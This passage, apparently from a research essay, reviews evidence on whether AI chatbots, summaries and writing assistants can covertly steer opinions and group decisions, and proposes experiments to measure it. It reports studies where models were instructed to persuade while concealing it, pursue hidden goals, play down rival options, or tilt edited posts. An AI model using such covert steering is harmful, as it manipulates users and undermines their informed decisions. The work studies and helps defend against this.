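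Simon and Altay lend this view some support by observing that politicians don't need AI-made falsehoods, because they can frame facts to suit themselves. Far-right politicians, for example, use real news stories about crimes by individual immigrants to support unfounded claims about immigrants in general.

None of this shows that AI systems are more even-handed than people. A ministry writes the instructions for its summariser, so the summary may still reflect the minister's hopes. Ministers are also more directly accountable to voters than AI companies are. Riker did not believe that elections reveal the will of the people. As Dowding explains it, Riker defended democracy on the grounds that voters can remove bad rulers, which works as long as bad rulers are more likely than good ones to lose office. Voters can punish a minister who abuses control of an agenda, but they cannot vote out the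 head of an AI company. They can still elect a government that regulates the company, and a ministry can change its supplier.

### Where the two views conflict

It is hard to be reassured both that steering hardly ever changes an outcome and that an even-handed machine would improve on a biased chair. If steering hardly ever changes an outcome, human agenda-setters never had much power, and nobody gains by replacing them. If they do have real power, AI systems would take it over, and it matters who controls those systems.

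A sceptic can avoid the conflict by arguing that steering may be weak in national elections, where voters have firm loyalties and rival parties watch each other, but stronger in committees and consultations, where officials have long practised it. This fits the evidence fairly well. Simon and Altay write about national elections and Mackie about experienced politicians, while the members of the flying club were amateurs who didn't know what their agenda was for. But the position doesn't remove the concern about AI in the decisions that get the least scrutiny.

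### The points in dispute

The two sides part on seven questions:

1. Does making a consideration more prominent change judgements as much as new information or reasons do? If salience effects are tiny beside argument effects, most of what remains is persuasion, which people can answer openly.
2. How strong is steering compared with open persuasion, and do people notice it? A weak effect that nobody notices could still decide a close vote, whereas people who notice a strong one may resist it.
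3. Do small tilts add up? Moving one voter in a hundred changes few decisions, unless the same tilt also affects many other votes or carries over from one decision to the next.
4. Does competition cancel them? Opponents and rival AI systems can supply what a summary left out, but this helps only if it reaches the same people before they decide.
5. Are AI systems worse than the human gatekeepers they replace? The answer depends on how many decisions each one affects and how easily people can remove it, as well as on the size of the tilt.
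6. Who would want to steer, and toward what? If developers have too little to gain and misaligned systems have no stable aim, what remains is accidental skew.
7. Can anyone measure a tilt when the two sides disagree about what a neutral version would be? If not, an accusation of steering will be about as hard to refute as it is to prove.

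## Does changing what people attend to move them as much as argument?

Some of the best-known evidence that emphasis can change political judgements comes from television. In the early 1980s Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch the evening news for several days. The researchers had secretly edited the broadcasts so that some viewers saw extra stories about one problem, such as the weakness of American defences. As they reported in *News That Matters* (1987), these viewers came to rate that problem as more important. They also gave more weight to the president's handling of it when judging him overall. Political scientists call this second effect priming.

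Priming may not work only through salience, the weight *w* in the road example, because viewers of a news story about weak defences also learn that the defences are weak. Viewers who think less of the president afterwards may have given defence more weight, or they may have learned something unwelcome about it.

### What panel surveys can separate

The same problem affects studies of real campaigns, which usually test for priming by measuring the link between people's views on an issue and their choice of candidate. If the link grows stronger after weeks of talk about the issue, the campaign seems to have made the issue matter more to that choice. But the link could also grow stronger for another reason, as a hypothetical election shows.

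Smith and Jones are running for mayor, and each has 100 supporters. In each group, 50 people want a road rebuilt and 50 don't. Smith then campaigns for rebuilding it and Jones campaigns against it. A survey after the campaign finds that 70 of Smith's 100 supporters want the road rebuilt, and only 30 of Jones's do.

People may have changed their votes to match their views on the road, with 20 who wanted it switching from Jones to Smith and 20 who didn't switching from Smith to Jones. Or they may have changed their views to match their candidate's, with 20 of Smith's supporters deciding they wanted the road and 20 of Jones's turning against it. Both explanations produce the same survey result. Researchers can distinguish them with a panel survey, which interviews the same people more than once and so records which answer each person changed.

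Even if 40 people did switch candidates, priming might not be the cause. Some may have already wanted the road and switched because they learned that Smith did too. To isolate priming, a researcher has to look at people who already knew both candidates' positions on the road.

In *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, Lenz (2009) used panel data to reanalyse four cases that earlier researchers had attributed to priming, and found little evidence of it. Some people had learned from campaigns and news coverage where the parties or candidates stood, and many of them then adopted their own side's position. In an article for YouGov before the 2012 American election, Lenz wrote that voters usually choose a candidate for reasons other than policy, such as the state of the economy, and then adopt that candidate's policy views.

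New Zealand's referendum on changing its flag followed the same pattern. Researchers running a long-term panel study asked people about the flag in 2013, before anyone had proposed the referendum, and again in 2016. In between, the National Party's leader campaigned for a new flag and the Labour Party's leader opposed one. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Voters’ Preexisting Opinions Shift to Align with Political Party Positions*, voters moved towards their party's position.

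Lenz's conclusion may not hold for everyone. Matthews (2017), in *Issue Priming Revisited*, points out that Lenz's analyses largely left out people who, in at least one interview, did not name a major party as their choice. With those people included, data from six national elections showed clear evidence of priming. This is roughly what the weights-and-scores model predicts, since a change of emphasis should matter most to people who are nearly undecided. Campaigns, or anyone using a biased chatbot to sway voters, would also most want to reach these people.

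The effect of attention probably also depends on how settled an opinion is. Tesler (2015), in *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions*, argues that attention to an issue makes people rely more on settled attitudes, such as those rooted in party loyalty or religion, but changes less settled ones. Few voters have a settled view on a minor ballot measure, so a chatbot that explains the measure is more likely to give them an opinion than to change how much weight they put on an existing one. A passing mention of which parties support the measure could influence them more than the order of the paragraphs.

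### Emphasis without new facts

Experiments can address the problem more directly by changing a message's emphasis while keeping its information the same. In the road example, everyone would read both the price and the accident figures, and only the emphasis would vary. In a working paper, *Can Citizens Be Framed?*, Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus argue that the usual framing experiment changes emphasis and information together. They separated the two and concluded that information changed people's opinions but emphasis did not.

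This affects how to read the much larger body of ordinary framing experiments. A 2022 meta-analysis by Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner pooled the results of 138 of them and found medium-sized effects on political attitudes but negligible effects on behaviour. By the usual benchmark, a medium effect is about half a standard deviation, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 69th percentile. If Leeper and Slothuus are right, much of the average effect on attitudes comes from the facts and reasons inside the frames. The negligible effect on behaviour is also a reason not to assume that a shift in attitudes produces an equal shift in votes.

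All emphasis may carry some information. In a review, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) treat framing effects as a sensible response to messages that communicate different things. Even the order of the facts can suggest which ones matter, and a reader who accepts that suggestion has changed a belief.

Argument doesn't move people very far either. *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (Coppock 2016) reports 20 survey experiments on political information. Whatever their background or starting opinion, people moved slightly in the direction of the information they received. So if salience effects are smaller than argument effects, they are small too.

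### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied selective coverage over several weeks in people's homes. They recruited 763 regular viewers of Fox News, the conservative American channel, who watched it about 14 hours a week. In September 2020, two months before the presidential election, they offered 304 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, and the other 459 were a comparison group, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. The researchers used weekly quizzes to check that the paid viewers were watching. Those viewers averaged 5.8 hours of CNN a week for nearly four weeks, according to Lempinen's *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (2022).

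Fox focused on race and the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, and played down the threat from COVID-19. CNN focused on the pandemic and President Trump's failures in handling it.

Watching CNN made people less likely to think that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes, and more likely to think that Trump's campaign was neglecting COVID precautions at its rallies. Viewers were also 13 percentage points less likely to agree that many more police officers would be shot if Joe Biden won, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022).

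Their priorities changed too. They were 11 points less likely to say that containing violent protesters was more important for the president than dealing with the coronavirus. They also became more favourable to voting by mail and more critical of Trump and other Republicans. But they didn't change party or warm to Biden, and their attitudes to race, climate change and policing stayed about the same.

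Viewers may have rated Trump lower because they gave the pandemic more weight, or because they learned that it was going worse than they had thought. The experiment can't fully separate these effects because it changed topics, facts, tone and presenters together. Broockman's description favours learning, since he said viewers began to realise that Trump might not be handling the virus as well as they had believed. A change in weights alone would not have changed that judgement. The version of the study published in 2025 also stresses learning. According to the summary *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, viewers learned about the topics CNN covered, and their attitudes on those topics became more moderate.

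Broockman and Kalla call the mechanism "partisan coverage filtering", in which an outlet reports the facts that suit its side, leaving its viewers with a biased set of facts. Kalla said that CNN does this too. CNN gave the Abraham Accords, the agreements between Israel and several Arab states that the Trump administration helped broker, about a fifteenth as much coverage as Fox did.

The differences were still substantial three days after the payments stopped. Two months later, most of the viewers were watching Fox again and had almost completely returned to their earlier opinions. Coppock, by contrast, found that most changes lasted, but Coppock's participants didn't necessarily return to a source that pushed the other way for 14 hours a week. Broockman and Kalla think that a favourite channel continually "replenishes" its viewers' beliefs. If so, a tilt in an assistant that people consult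 every day could keep influencing them even if the effect of each answer faded, because the next answer would renew it.

### Chatbots and the defence budget

*Hey Google, What is in the News?* (2025) found little sign that older voice assistants influence their users' priorities. The study surveyed 352 people in the Netherlands over seven days about which issues mattered most, comparing those who got news from assistants such as Google Assistant with those who used social media or news websites. The results did not support its hypotheses, and the assistants' users were less likely to agree on the country's most important issues. Because this was a survey and not an experiment, the assistants may not have caused the difference.

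In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of framing in conversation. American participants rated their support for defence spending from 1 (cut it substantially) to 8 (raise it substantially), exchanged at least six messages with one of three chatbots built on an OpenAI model, and then rated their support again. One chatbot favoured lower spending, one favoured higher spending and one was neutral. According to the paper, all three gave the same accurate facts and differed only in the values they appealed to.

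| Chatbot | Average change in rating | Liberals who went up / stayed / went down | Conservatives who went up / stayed / went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower spending | −0.44 | 5 / 25 / 16 | 12 / 15 / 8 |
| Neutral | −0.25 | 9 / 50 / 9 | 9 / 20 / 6 |
| Higher spending | +0.18 | 23 / 32 / 7 | 16 / 13 / 4 |

The two slanted chatbots left their users 0.63 points apart on average, a gap too large to put down to chance. Users of the chatbot for higher spending also differed clearly from users of the neutral one, by 0.43 points. Support fell by 0.44 points among users of the chatbot for lower spending, but it also fell by 0.25 among users of the neutral one, and the 0.19-point difference could easily be chance.

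The paper also reports a backfire effect, in which people hardened their position when a chatbot appealed to values they didn't share. It counts 32 of the 62 liberals who talked to the chatbot promoting higher spending as having hardened, but 32 is the number whose ratings stayed the same. Only seven (11%) lowered their ratings, compared with 13% of liberals who talked to the neutral chatbot. Many liberals had started at the bottom of the scale and could go no lower, so the ratings may hide some hardening. Among conservatives, 12 of 35 raised their ratings after talking to the chatbot promoting lower spending, compared with 9 of 35 after talking to the neutral one.

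Some participants argued with the chatbots, and a few swore at them, but people can resist an argument without moving further from its conclusion. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, looked for such backlash in three large survey experiments and found none, even in conditions that should have favoured it. The results from Wise and colleagues are not strong enough to overturn that finding.

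The loss of participants may also have skewed the results. Of 514 recruits, more than a third (178) dropped out or did not meet the study's requirements. Some lost their connection, and others sent fewer than six messages or left the questionnaire unfinished. If liberals irritated by the chatbot for higher spending quit early, those who stayed would be easier to persuade, and the chatbot would look more effective than it was. There is no obvious sign of this in the final groups, where liberals made up 54% of that chatbot's users and 56% of the neutral one's, but these percentages can't show whether the liberals who left were the most stubborn.

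The larger doubt is whether the three chatbots gave people the same information. The instructions for both slanted chatbots told them to "persuasively convince" the user to raise or lower the budget. They gave different reasons, even if every statement was true: one talked about moving money to schools and healthcare, and the other about jobs, new technology and secure trade routes. Wise and colleagues say that some of the liberals who raised their ratings had learned something new, such as the military's part in developing technology. One conservative who moved up two points told the chatbot that higher spending sounded beneficial "now that you have explained it a bit more".

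The study is therefore better evidence that a chatbot can argue for a side without saying so than that a change of values alone moves opinion. The ratings for other kinds of spending support this reading. If talk of schools had made people give education more weight in general, their support for school spending might have risen too, but the chatbots did not significantly change it.

In a related experiment, *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher, Shangbin Feng and colleagues had people consult language models with a partisan bias while forming opinions on policy and dividing up a public budget. As Wise and colleagues describe the results, people's opinions and allocations moved towards the model's bias, even when their own party leaned the other way. The models differed more in their framing than in their persuasive techniques, with some stressing security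 and others fairness. Fisher and colleagues chose obscure policies so that few participants would have firm views beforehand. On Tesler's account, people in that position form opinions from what they are told, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of salience either.

### Selecting from true facts

Steering may still be powerful even though salience effects are small. An AI system that summarises a consultation chooses which facts to include, and every fact a reader didn't already know can produce an argument effect. An accurate summary that gives a road's price but not its accident record can change what readers believe about the road, just as watching CNN for a month changed what Fox viewers believed about the pandemic.

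The distinction affects what would fix the problem. Someone who knows both the price and the accident record, but has been dwelling on the price, may only need time to think again, but more thought won't reveal the accident record to someone who never saw it. A reviewer would have to compare the summary with the original submissions to find what is missing, because every sentence in the summary is accurate and checking them one by one won't expose the omission.

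This distinction also affects whom an AI system could influence. A system that could only change how much weight people give to different considerations would have to find people who were torn between two of them. A system that selects facts can also influence people who have no view, and on most local questions that is nearly everyone. This advantage may grow with the amount of information the system supplies, because studies of open persuasion by AI find that messages dense with information work best.

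### An experiment on an AI adviser

An experiment could separate these effects by giving people different summaries of the same ballot measure, supposedly from an AI adviser. The researchers would start with ten true facts about the road, five on cost and five on safety, and fix the wording in advance so that a live chatbot couldn't add arguments of its own. They would then compare three pairs of summaries:

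| The two summaries compared | What readers are told | What a gap in votes would measure |
|---|---|---|
| All ten facts, cost first or safety first | A computer chose the order at random | Attention |
| All ten facts, cost first or safety first | Nothing about the order | Attention, plus what readers infer from the order |
| Only the five cost facts, or only the five safety facts | Nothing about the selection | Mostly new information |

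Each comparison is between two summaries tilted in opposite directions, so nobody has to agree on a neutral one first. In the pairs with all ten facts, everyone would need to learn the facts and pass a short quiz before seeing the summary. Otherwise, someone who stopped reading halfway would learn about cost from one version and safety from the other, so the order would affect which facts they learned.

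Besides asking for a vote, the researchers would have participants estimate the road's price and the number of accidents it would prevent, both before and after the summary, to measure changes in belief. Participants would also choose between pairs of imaginary roads, for example one that costs £2 million less and one that prevents three more injuries a year. From enough of these choices, the researchers could estimate how much safety a person would trade for money, and so how much weight they give each consideration. A salience effect would change this trade-off but not the estimates, while an argument effect would usually change the estimates but not the trade-off. The researchers would repeat the questions a month later to see which changes last. They would also ask everyone for a final vote, including people who gave up partway, so that drop-outs distort the results less.

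The experiment would need about 400 people for each version of the summary to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap in an evenly split vote. For a three-point gap, which could still decide a close referendum, it would need about 4,400 per version. Wise and colleagues had 336 people across three chatbots, so they could have missed a salience effect of that size.

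## Is hidden steering stronger than open persuasion, and do people notice it?

In experiments, people seldom notice when an AI system favours one option. There is much less evidence that hiding the influence makes it stronger, and in the most direct comparison hidden influence was weaker. Detection and effectiveness have to be judged separately because people can miss a bias that barely affects them, or notice one and still go along with it.

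What a system hides also matters. A chatbot can argue openly for a policy while hiding that someone instructed it to take that side. Or it can hide the argument itself, by choosing which options and facts people see and leaving them to draw the conclusion. Steering means hiding the argument, but most experiments so far have tested only hidden instructions.

### How far open argument moves people

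*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the main benchmark for open persuasion. In experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. On average, a conversation moved people's agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move agreement by an estimated 15.9 points. Reading a 200-word persuasive message moved it by about 7 points.

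Instructions to give facts and evidence worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values, and tailoring the argument to the individual increased persuasion by less than a point. But about 30% of the checkable claims from the most persuasive set-ups were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and had three weeks' notice. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. The advantage seems to come from the volume of text. The AI systems wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. An AI system restricted to human speed and length only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

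The same researchers tested behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p, and an AI system raised it by 21p. But after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

AI can also be more persuasive than real campaign material. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested arguments for charging immigrants who are in the United States illegally the same college tuition as other state residents. Conversations with AI raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video.

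Hidden steering would therefore need a large effect to be stronger than open persuasion. People who hear an open argument also know which side it favours, although they may not be able to judge how accurate it is. In the study with debaters, people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

### Choosing a book

The most direct test of hidden influence is a shopping experiment. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software secretly labelled a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so if promotion had no effect, people would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest chatted with one of five leading models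 of early 2026, which displayed its recommendations in a row.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model instructed to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
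| Chat, model instructed to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

After choosing, participants said whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

Listing sponsored books first had little effect on its own. On the search page, how often people chose them was not measurably different from chance. In the chat, people chose them significantly more often than chance, by about seven points, but not significantly more often than on the search page. Salvi and colleagues planned for about 400 people in each group, enough to detect a gap of roughly ten points, so they could have missed a smaller gap that would matter in a close vote.

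The weak effect of order here isn't evidence against the influence of the flying club's agenda, because that agenda eliminated options, whereas a book listed fifth could still be chosen.

Instructing the model to persuade had a far larger effect than order, but concealing the persuasion cut that effect by about half, from 41 points above the 20% chance rate to 21. Detection accuracy fell by a similar proportion, from 17.9% to 9.5%.

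The comparison between labelled and concealed persuasion is the most useful for judging whether hidden influence is stronger. The two groups took part at the same time, and labelled persuasion was 15 points more effective. Unlike the labels, the instruction to conceal persuasion changed how the model wrote. The model tailored its recommendations less to the reader and was less dismissive of the other books. Such differences accounted for more than half of the gap between ordinary and concealed persuasion.

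The tactics that best predicted the choice of a sponsored book were those that played down the alternatives. The models added caveats about unsponsored books or described them in a bland line that gave no reason to read them. Praise for the sponsored book was nearly universal, so its effect was hard to measure. These findings are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. They still fit the idea that a summary can favour one option by neglecting the rest.

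In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) found that how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, they gave the model a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance and health. In some conversations, they also told it to use manipulative techniques.

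Only 22% of the book-buyers who met ordinary persuasion reported any bias, as did 15% of those who met concealed persuasion. Some of these reports were probably guesses, because the published figures imply that about 10% of people in the two groups without persuasion also reported bias, and most of the books they named were not sponsored. Concealed persuasion therefore aroused only a little more suspicion than no persuasion at all.

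The size of these effects may not carry over to decisions that people care about. Participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, and only about a third kept the book, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. The proportion was about the same with and without persuasion, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign that the models had created real interest in the books. But most participants took the dollar, which means they valued their choice at less than that, and people who care that little are probably easy to redirect.

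Each participant also chose alone, and the experiment didn't remove any option for the sponsors' benefit. In the chats, a search tool narrowed thousands of books to five at a time, one of them sponsored. A seller who controlled that step could have offered five sponsored books, and everyone who chose from that list would have chosen a sponsored book without any persuasion.

### Slanted summaries

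Search engines now often place an AI summary on the results page, and someone decides what it includes. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four that were neutral. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary that emphasised either the benefits or the harms, using only information already on the page.

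On a six-point scale, the summaries of benefits moved attitudes 0.38 points towards approval, and the summaries of harms moved them 0.40 points towards disapproval. These shifts are 7% or 8% of the scale's length, close to the 7-point effect of the openly persuasive messages in the 2025 benchmark. The comparison is rough because the topics, questions and participants differed, but it suggests that a slanted selection can shift attitudes about as much as a short open argument, and gives no reason to think it shifts them much more.

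Effects on policy views were less consistent. Summaries of harms shifted them by 0.34 points, but summaries of benefits made no clear difference. As with the books, whether a summary appeared mattered more than where. A summary at the top of the page affected attitudes slightly more than one in the middle, but its position made no measurable difference to policy views.

The summaries probably influenced people partly by informing them, not only by making some facts more salient. Although every page contained all the facts, people rarely read every search result, so the summary probably determined which facts many of them took in. Xu and colleagues also found that people who knew less about a topic were more easily moved by summaries of its benefits, as one would expect if they were learning from them.

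### Writing with a biased assistant

Writing assistants work differently, because the user produces the slanted text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some were given an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their opinions in a later survey.

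*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found the same in two experiments with 2,582 people. Most participants didn't realise the suggestions were biased. The issues included the death penalty and felons' voting rights (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*), so the effect extends to subjects on which many people already have views.

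Interviews help explain why people miss the bias. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) replayed writing sessions to 19 people who had just used a biased assistant and asked what they had been thinking. Many had switched from asking what they thought about social media to asking whether they agreed with the latest suggestion. They felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, but they had no say over which ideas the assistant offered.

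One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another noticed that the suggestions were all positive and disliked them, but still spent time arguing against their points. Even writers who resist the assistant's conclusion may end up writing about the topics it suggests. Bhat and colleagues saw the same pattern in records of 1,291 earlier sessions, where the topics the assistant suggested most often also took up more of the finished essays.

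These experiments are the best evidence that hidden influence can be stronger than open argument. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. However, the extra effect may come from the act of writing, since people who put a view into their own words can persuade themselves of it. If secrecy were responsible, telling people about the bias should weaken the effect, but warnings before or after the task made no difference. This surprised the researchers because such warnings had worked against misinformation, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

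### What people need to be told

Warnings work better in ordinary conversation, if they say enough. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The researchers picked issues on which AI had already proved persuasive. The chatbot behaved identically for everyone, but participants received different information about it:

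| What participants learned | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| That they were talking to an AI | 13.1 points |
| That they were talking to an AI, what it would argue for, and its instructions | 6.3 points |

The "AI" label made no difference, probably because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. The fuller notice, which quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its goal, halved the effect. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which is the same information the label gave.

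Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took their chatbot's instructions from the 2025 benchmark, so their experiment also qualifies that benchmark's findings. Some of the persuasion in the benchmark stated its conclusion openly without disclosing its purpose. The same kind of argument is about half as effective when people know its purpose.

This result differs from that of the book experiment, in which concealment halved the effect, because the two experiments hid different things. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot argued equally hard whether or not people knew its purpose, so secrecy did not make it less persuasive. The bookselling models had to hide the persuasion itself, which they did by persuading less. Someone who wants to steer a decision would therefore do best to hide who is behind an argument and make it at full strength. Opponents could still see and answer that argument, which steering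 is supposed to prevent.

More detailed warnings may do better still. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that highlights manipulative phrases in each reply and explains what the system may be trying to achieve. Among 488 people seeking advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, those with the interface moved 78% less towards that objective. Smith and colleagues had made the chatbot subtler for this experiment because it was so pushy in an earlier pilot that people recognised the manipulation unaided.

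General warnings can also help when there is a correct answer. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), emphasising the risk of AI error made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions in medical tasks. The "Sponsored" labels, by contrast, barely reduced sales. They identified the promoted books but didn't show that the model was playing down the others.

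All these warnings depend on somebody who knows about the tilt and is willing to disclose it.

### Removing an option from a group decision

These experiments measure what individuals buy, write or think, so none of them tests the kind of agenda control that worked on the flying club. Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI system can change a real group's decision by dropping an option before the group discusses it.

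Two studies come close to testing this. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) gave an AI participant in group discussions a preference that the human members didn't know about, but the AI was only one voice in the discussion and did not decide what the group could choose. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) put 1,475 people into groups of five to choose among set options for an international sporting event, and gave some groups an AI facilitator. The facilitator only organised the discussion and had no information about the options, so it couldn't favour any of them.

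A trial could use similar groups of five, each choosing one of six routes for a road after reading an AI summary of the proposals. Like Levine and Plott, the researchers would use payments to set members' preferences. For example, they could reward one member for every accident the winning route prevents and another for every pound it saves. The researchers would then know how each member ranks every route, including any the group never saw. They would pick a target route that usually loses a fair vote but has a realistic chance of winning, and identify its strongest rival.

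| Version of the summary | What the group reads |
|---|---|
| Full list | All six routes, in random order |
| Order | All six, with the target first |
| Open argument | All six, with an explicit case for the target |
| Playing down | All six, with caveats and a flat description for the strongest rival |
| Targeted removal | Five routes, without the strongest rival |
| Random removal | Five routes, without one picked at random from the target's rivals |

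The trial needs a version with a random removal because shortening the list helps the target no matter which rival is removed. The difference between the two removal versions would show how much an AI system gains by knowing which option to drop. The trial would need about 160 groups for each version, or about 4,800 people in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the target's success rate from 30% to 45%.

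After the vote, members would say whether the summary had left anything out or treated any route unfairly. Groups given the full list would also answer, to show how often people suspect an omission that never happened. A group has an advantage because a single alert member can warn the others. If each member independently had a 15% chance of reporting bias, the rate among people exposed to concealed persuasion in the book experiment, at least one of the five would report it in about 55% of groups. But a missing route may be harder to spot than a slanted description, and a member who suspects something must also speak up before the vote and convince at least some of the others.

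## Do small tilts add up across a group?

People form opinions partly from one another, so a tilt that AI introduces into one person's post can reach people who never used the AI. If readers pick up some of that tilt and AI then edits their posts too, the effect on the group could grow larger than the effect on any single post. The effect could also fade, because people tend to hold on to what they already think.

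### A tilt introduced by editing

For more than two years, LinkedIn offered its users an AI tool for improving their posts. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested how this kind of editing affects opinions. They gave nine language models human-written texts on contested topics such as abortion, feminism and climate change, and asked for a more polished or engaging version that kept the user's voice and meaning.

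Software then scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with texts that people had labelled. The tilt of an edit is the score after the edit minus the score before it, so a post that goes from 0.70 to 0.78 has a tilt of +0.08.

All nine models tilted the posts they edited, and models from different companies mostly leaned the same way. A model's tilt correlated only moderately (r = .41) with the opinion it expressed when asked for a statement on the topic. The models spoke favourably of atheism, for example, but edited posts against it. Testing a model only by asking for its opinions could therefore miss a tilt in its editing.

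These results exclude edits that reversed a post's stance, because a user would be unlikely to publish them. Such reversals were common on some topics. Google's Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, edited 61% of the posts opposing feminism into ones that the software scored as favourable to it, but reversed only 0.4% of the favourable posts. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna were 19% and 0.9%.

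The scoring may account for some of the tilt, because the software classified only 82% of the original feminism posts correctly and might score a more cheerful tone as support. Human readers are a useful check. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 British adults write political paragraphs with and without AI, and 10,017 readers rate the results without knowing about the AI. With AI, writers seemed 9.6 points more optimistic on a 100-point scale and 4.5 points more extreme. But the added extremity need not tilt the group toward either side, since the average can stay the same if supporters and opponents both seem more extreme.

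The same experiment suggests that users won't remove a tilt themselves. Röttger and colleagues asked writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but the writers changed it only 23% of the time, usually slightly. Warning them that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect.

### From one post to a network

To study what happens next, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person starts with an innate opinion. In every round, their new opinion is a weighted average of that innate opinion, with weight λ, and their neighbours' opinions as the AI presents them, with weight 1 − λ. More stubborn people have a higher λ.

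The AI turns an opinion *x* into

f(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν.

Here ν is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged, and 1 − *m* is how strongly it pulls other opinions towards ν. In effect, everyone has an extra neighbour whose opinion is always ν.

Suppose λ = 0.3, *m* = 0.9 and ν = 0.8, and the average innate opinion is 0.4, which is mildly against. Editing moves the average post from 0.40 to 0.44, a one-off tilt of 0.04. Because people give others' posts 70% of the weight, the average opinion after one round is 0.428. The AI then edits posts that start from 0.428, and after the second round the average is about 0.446. It stops moving at the value *z* that reproduces itself:

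*z* = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × (0.9*z* + 0.1 × 0.8), which gives *z* ≈ 0.476.

The eventual shift is about 0.076, nearly twice the one-off tilt. In general, the one-off tilt is multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)).

This formula assumes that the AI edits everyone's posts, that everyone is equally stubborn, and that each person exerts as much total influence as they receive, as in a network of friends who influence each other equally. The multiplier exceeds 1 only if *m*(1 − λ) is greater than λ. It can never exceed (1 − λ)/λ, so a tilt grows only when people give others more weight than their own starting opinion.

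Tsirtsis and colleagues then dropped some of these assumptions and ran simulations on real social networks, including one of about 81,000 Twitter users. They gave the users invented opinions and levels of stubbornness, had 60% of them always post through Gemma, and used Gemma's measured tilt instead of a straight-line formula. On abortion, the average opinion always moved in the direction of the tilt, by up to 8.9 times the one-off amount.

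Under the linear formula, the simulations' maximum multiplier of 8.9 would require people to give their own starting opinion only about a tenth of the weight. The formula doesn't strictly apply to the simulations, but they too produced larger shifts when people were less stubborn. The multiplier can also be large because the one-off tilt is tiny, so 8.9 alone doesn't show that opinion moved far.

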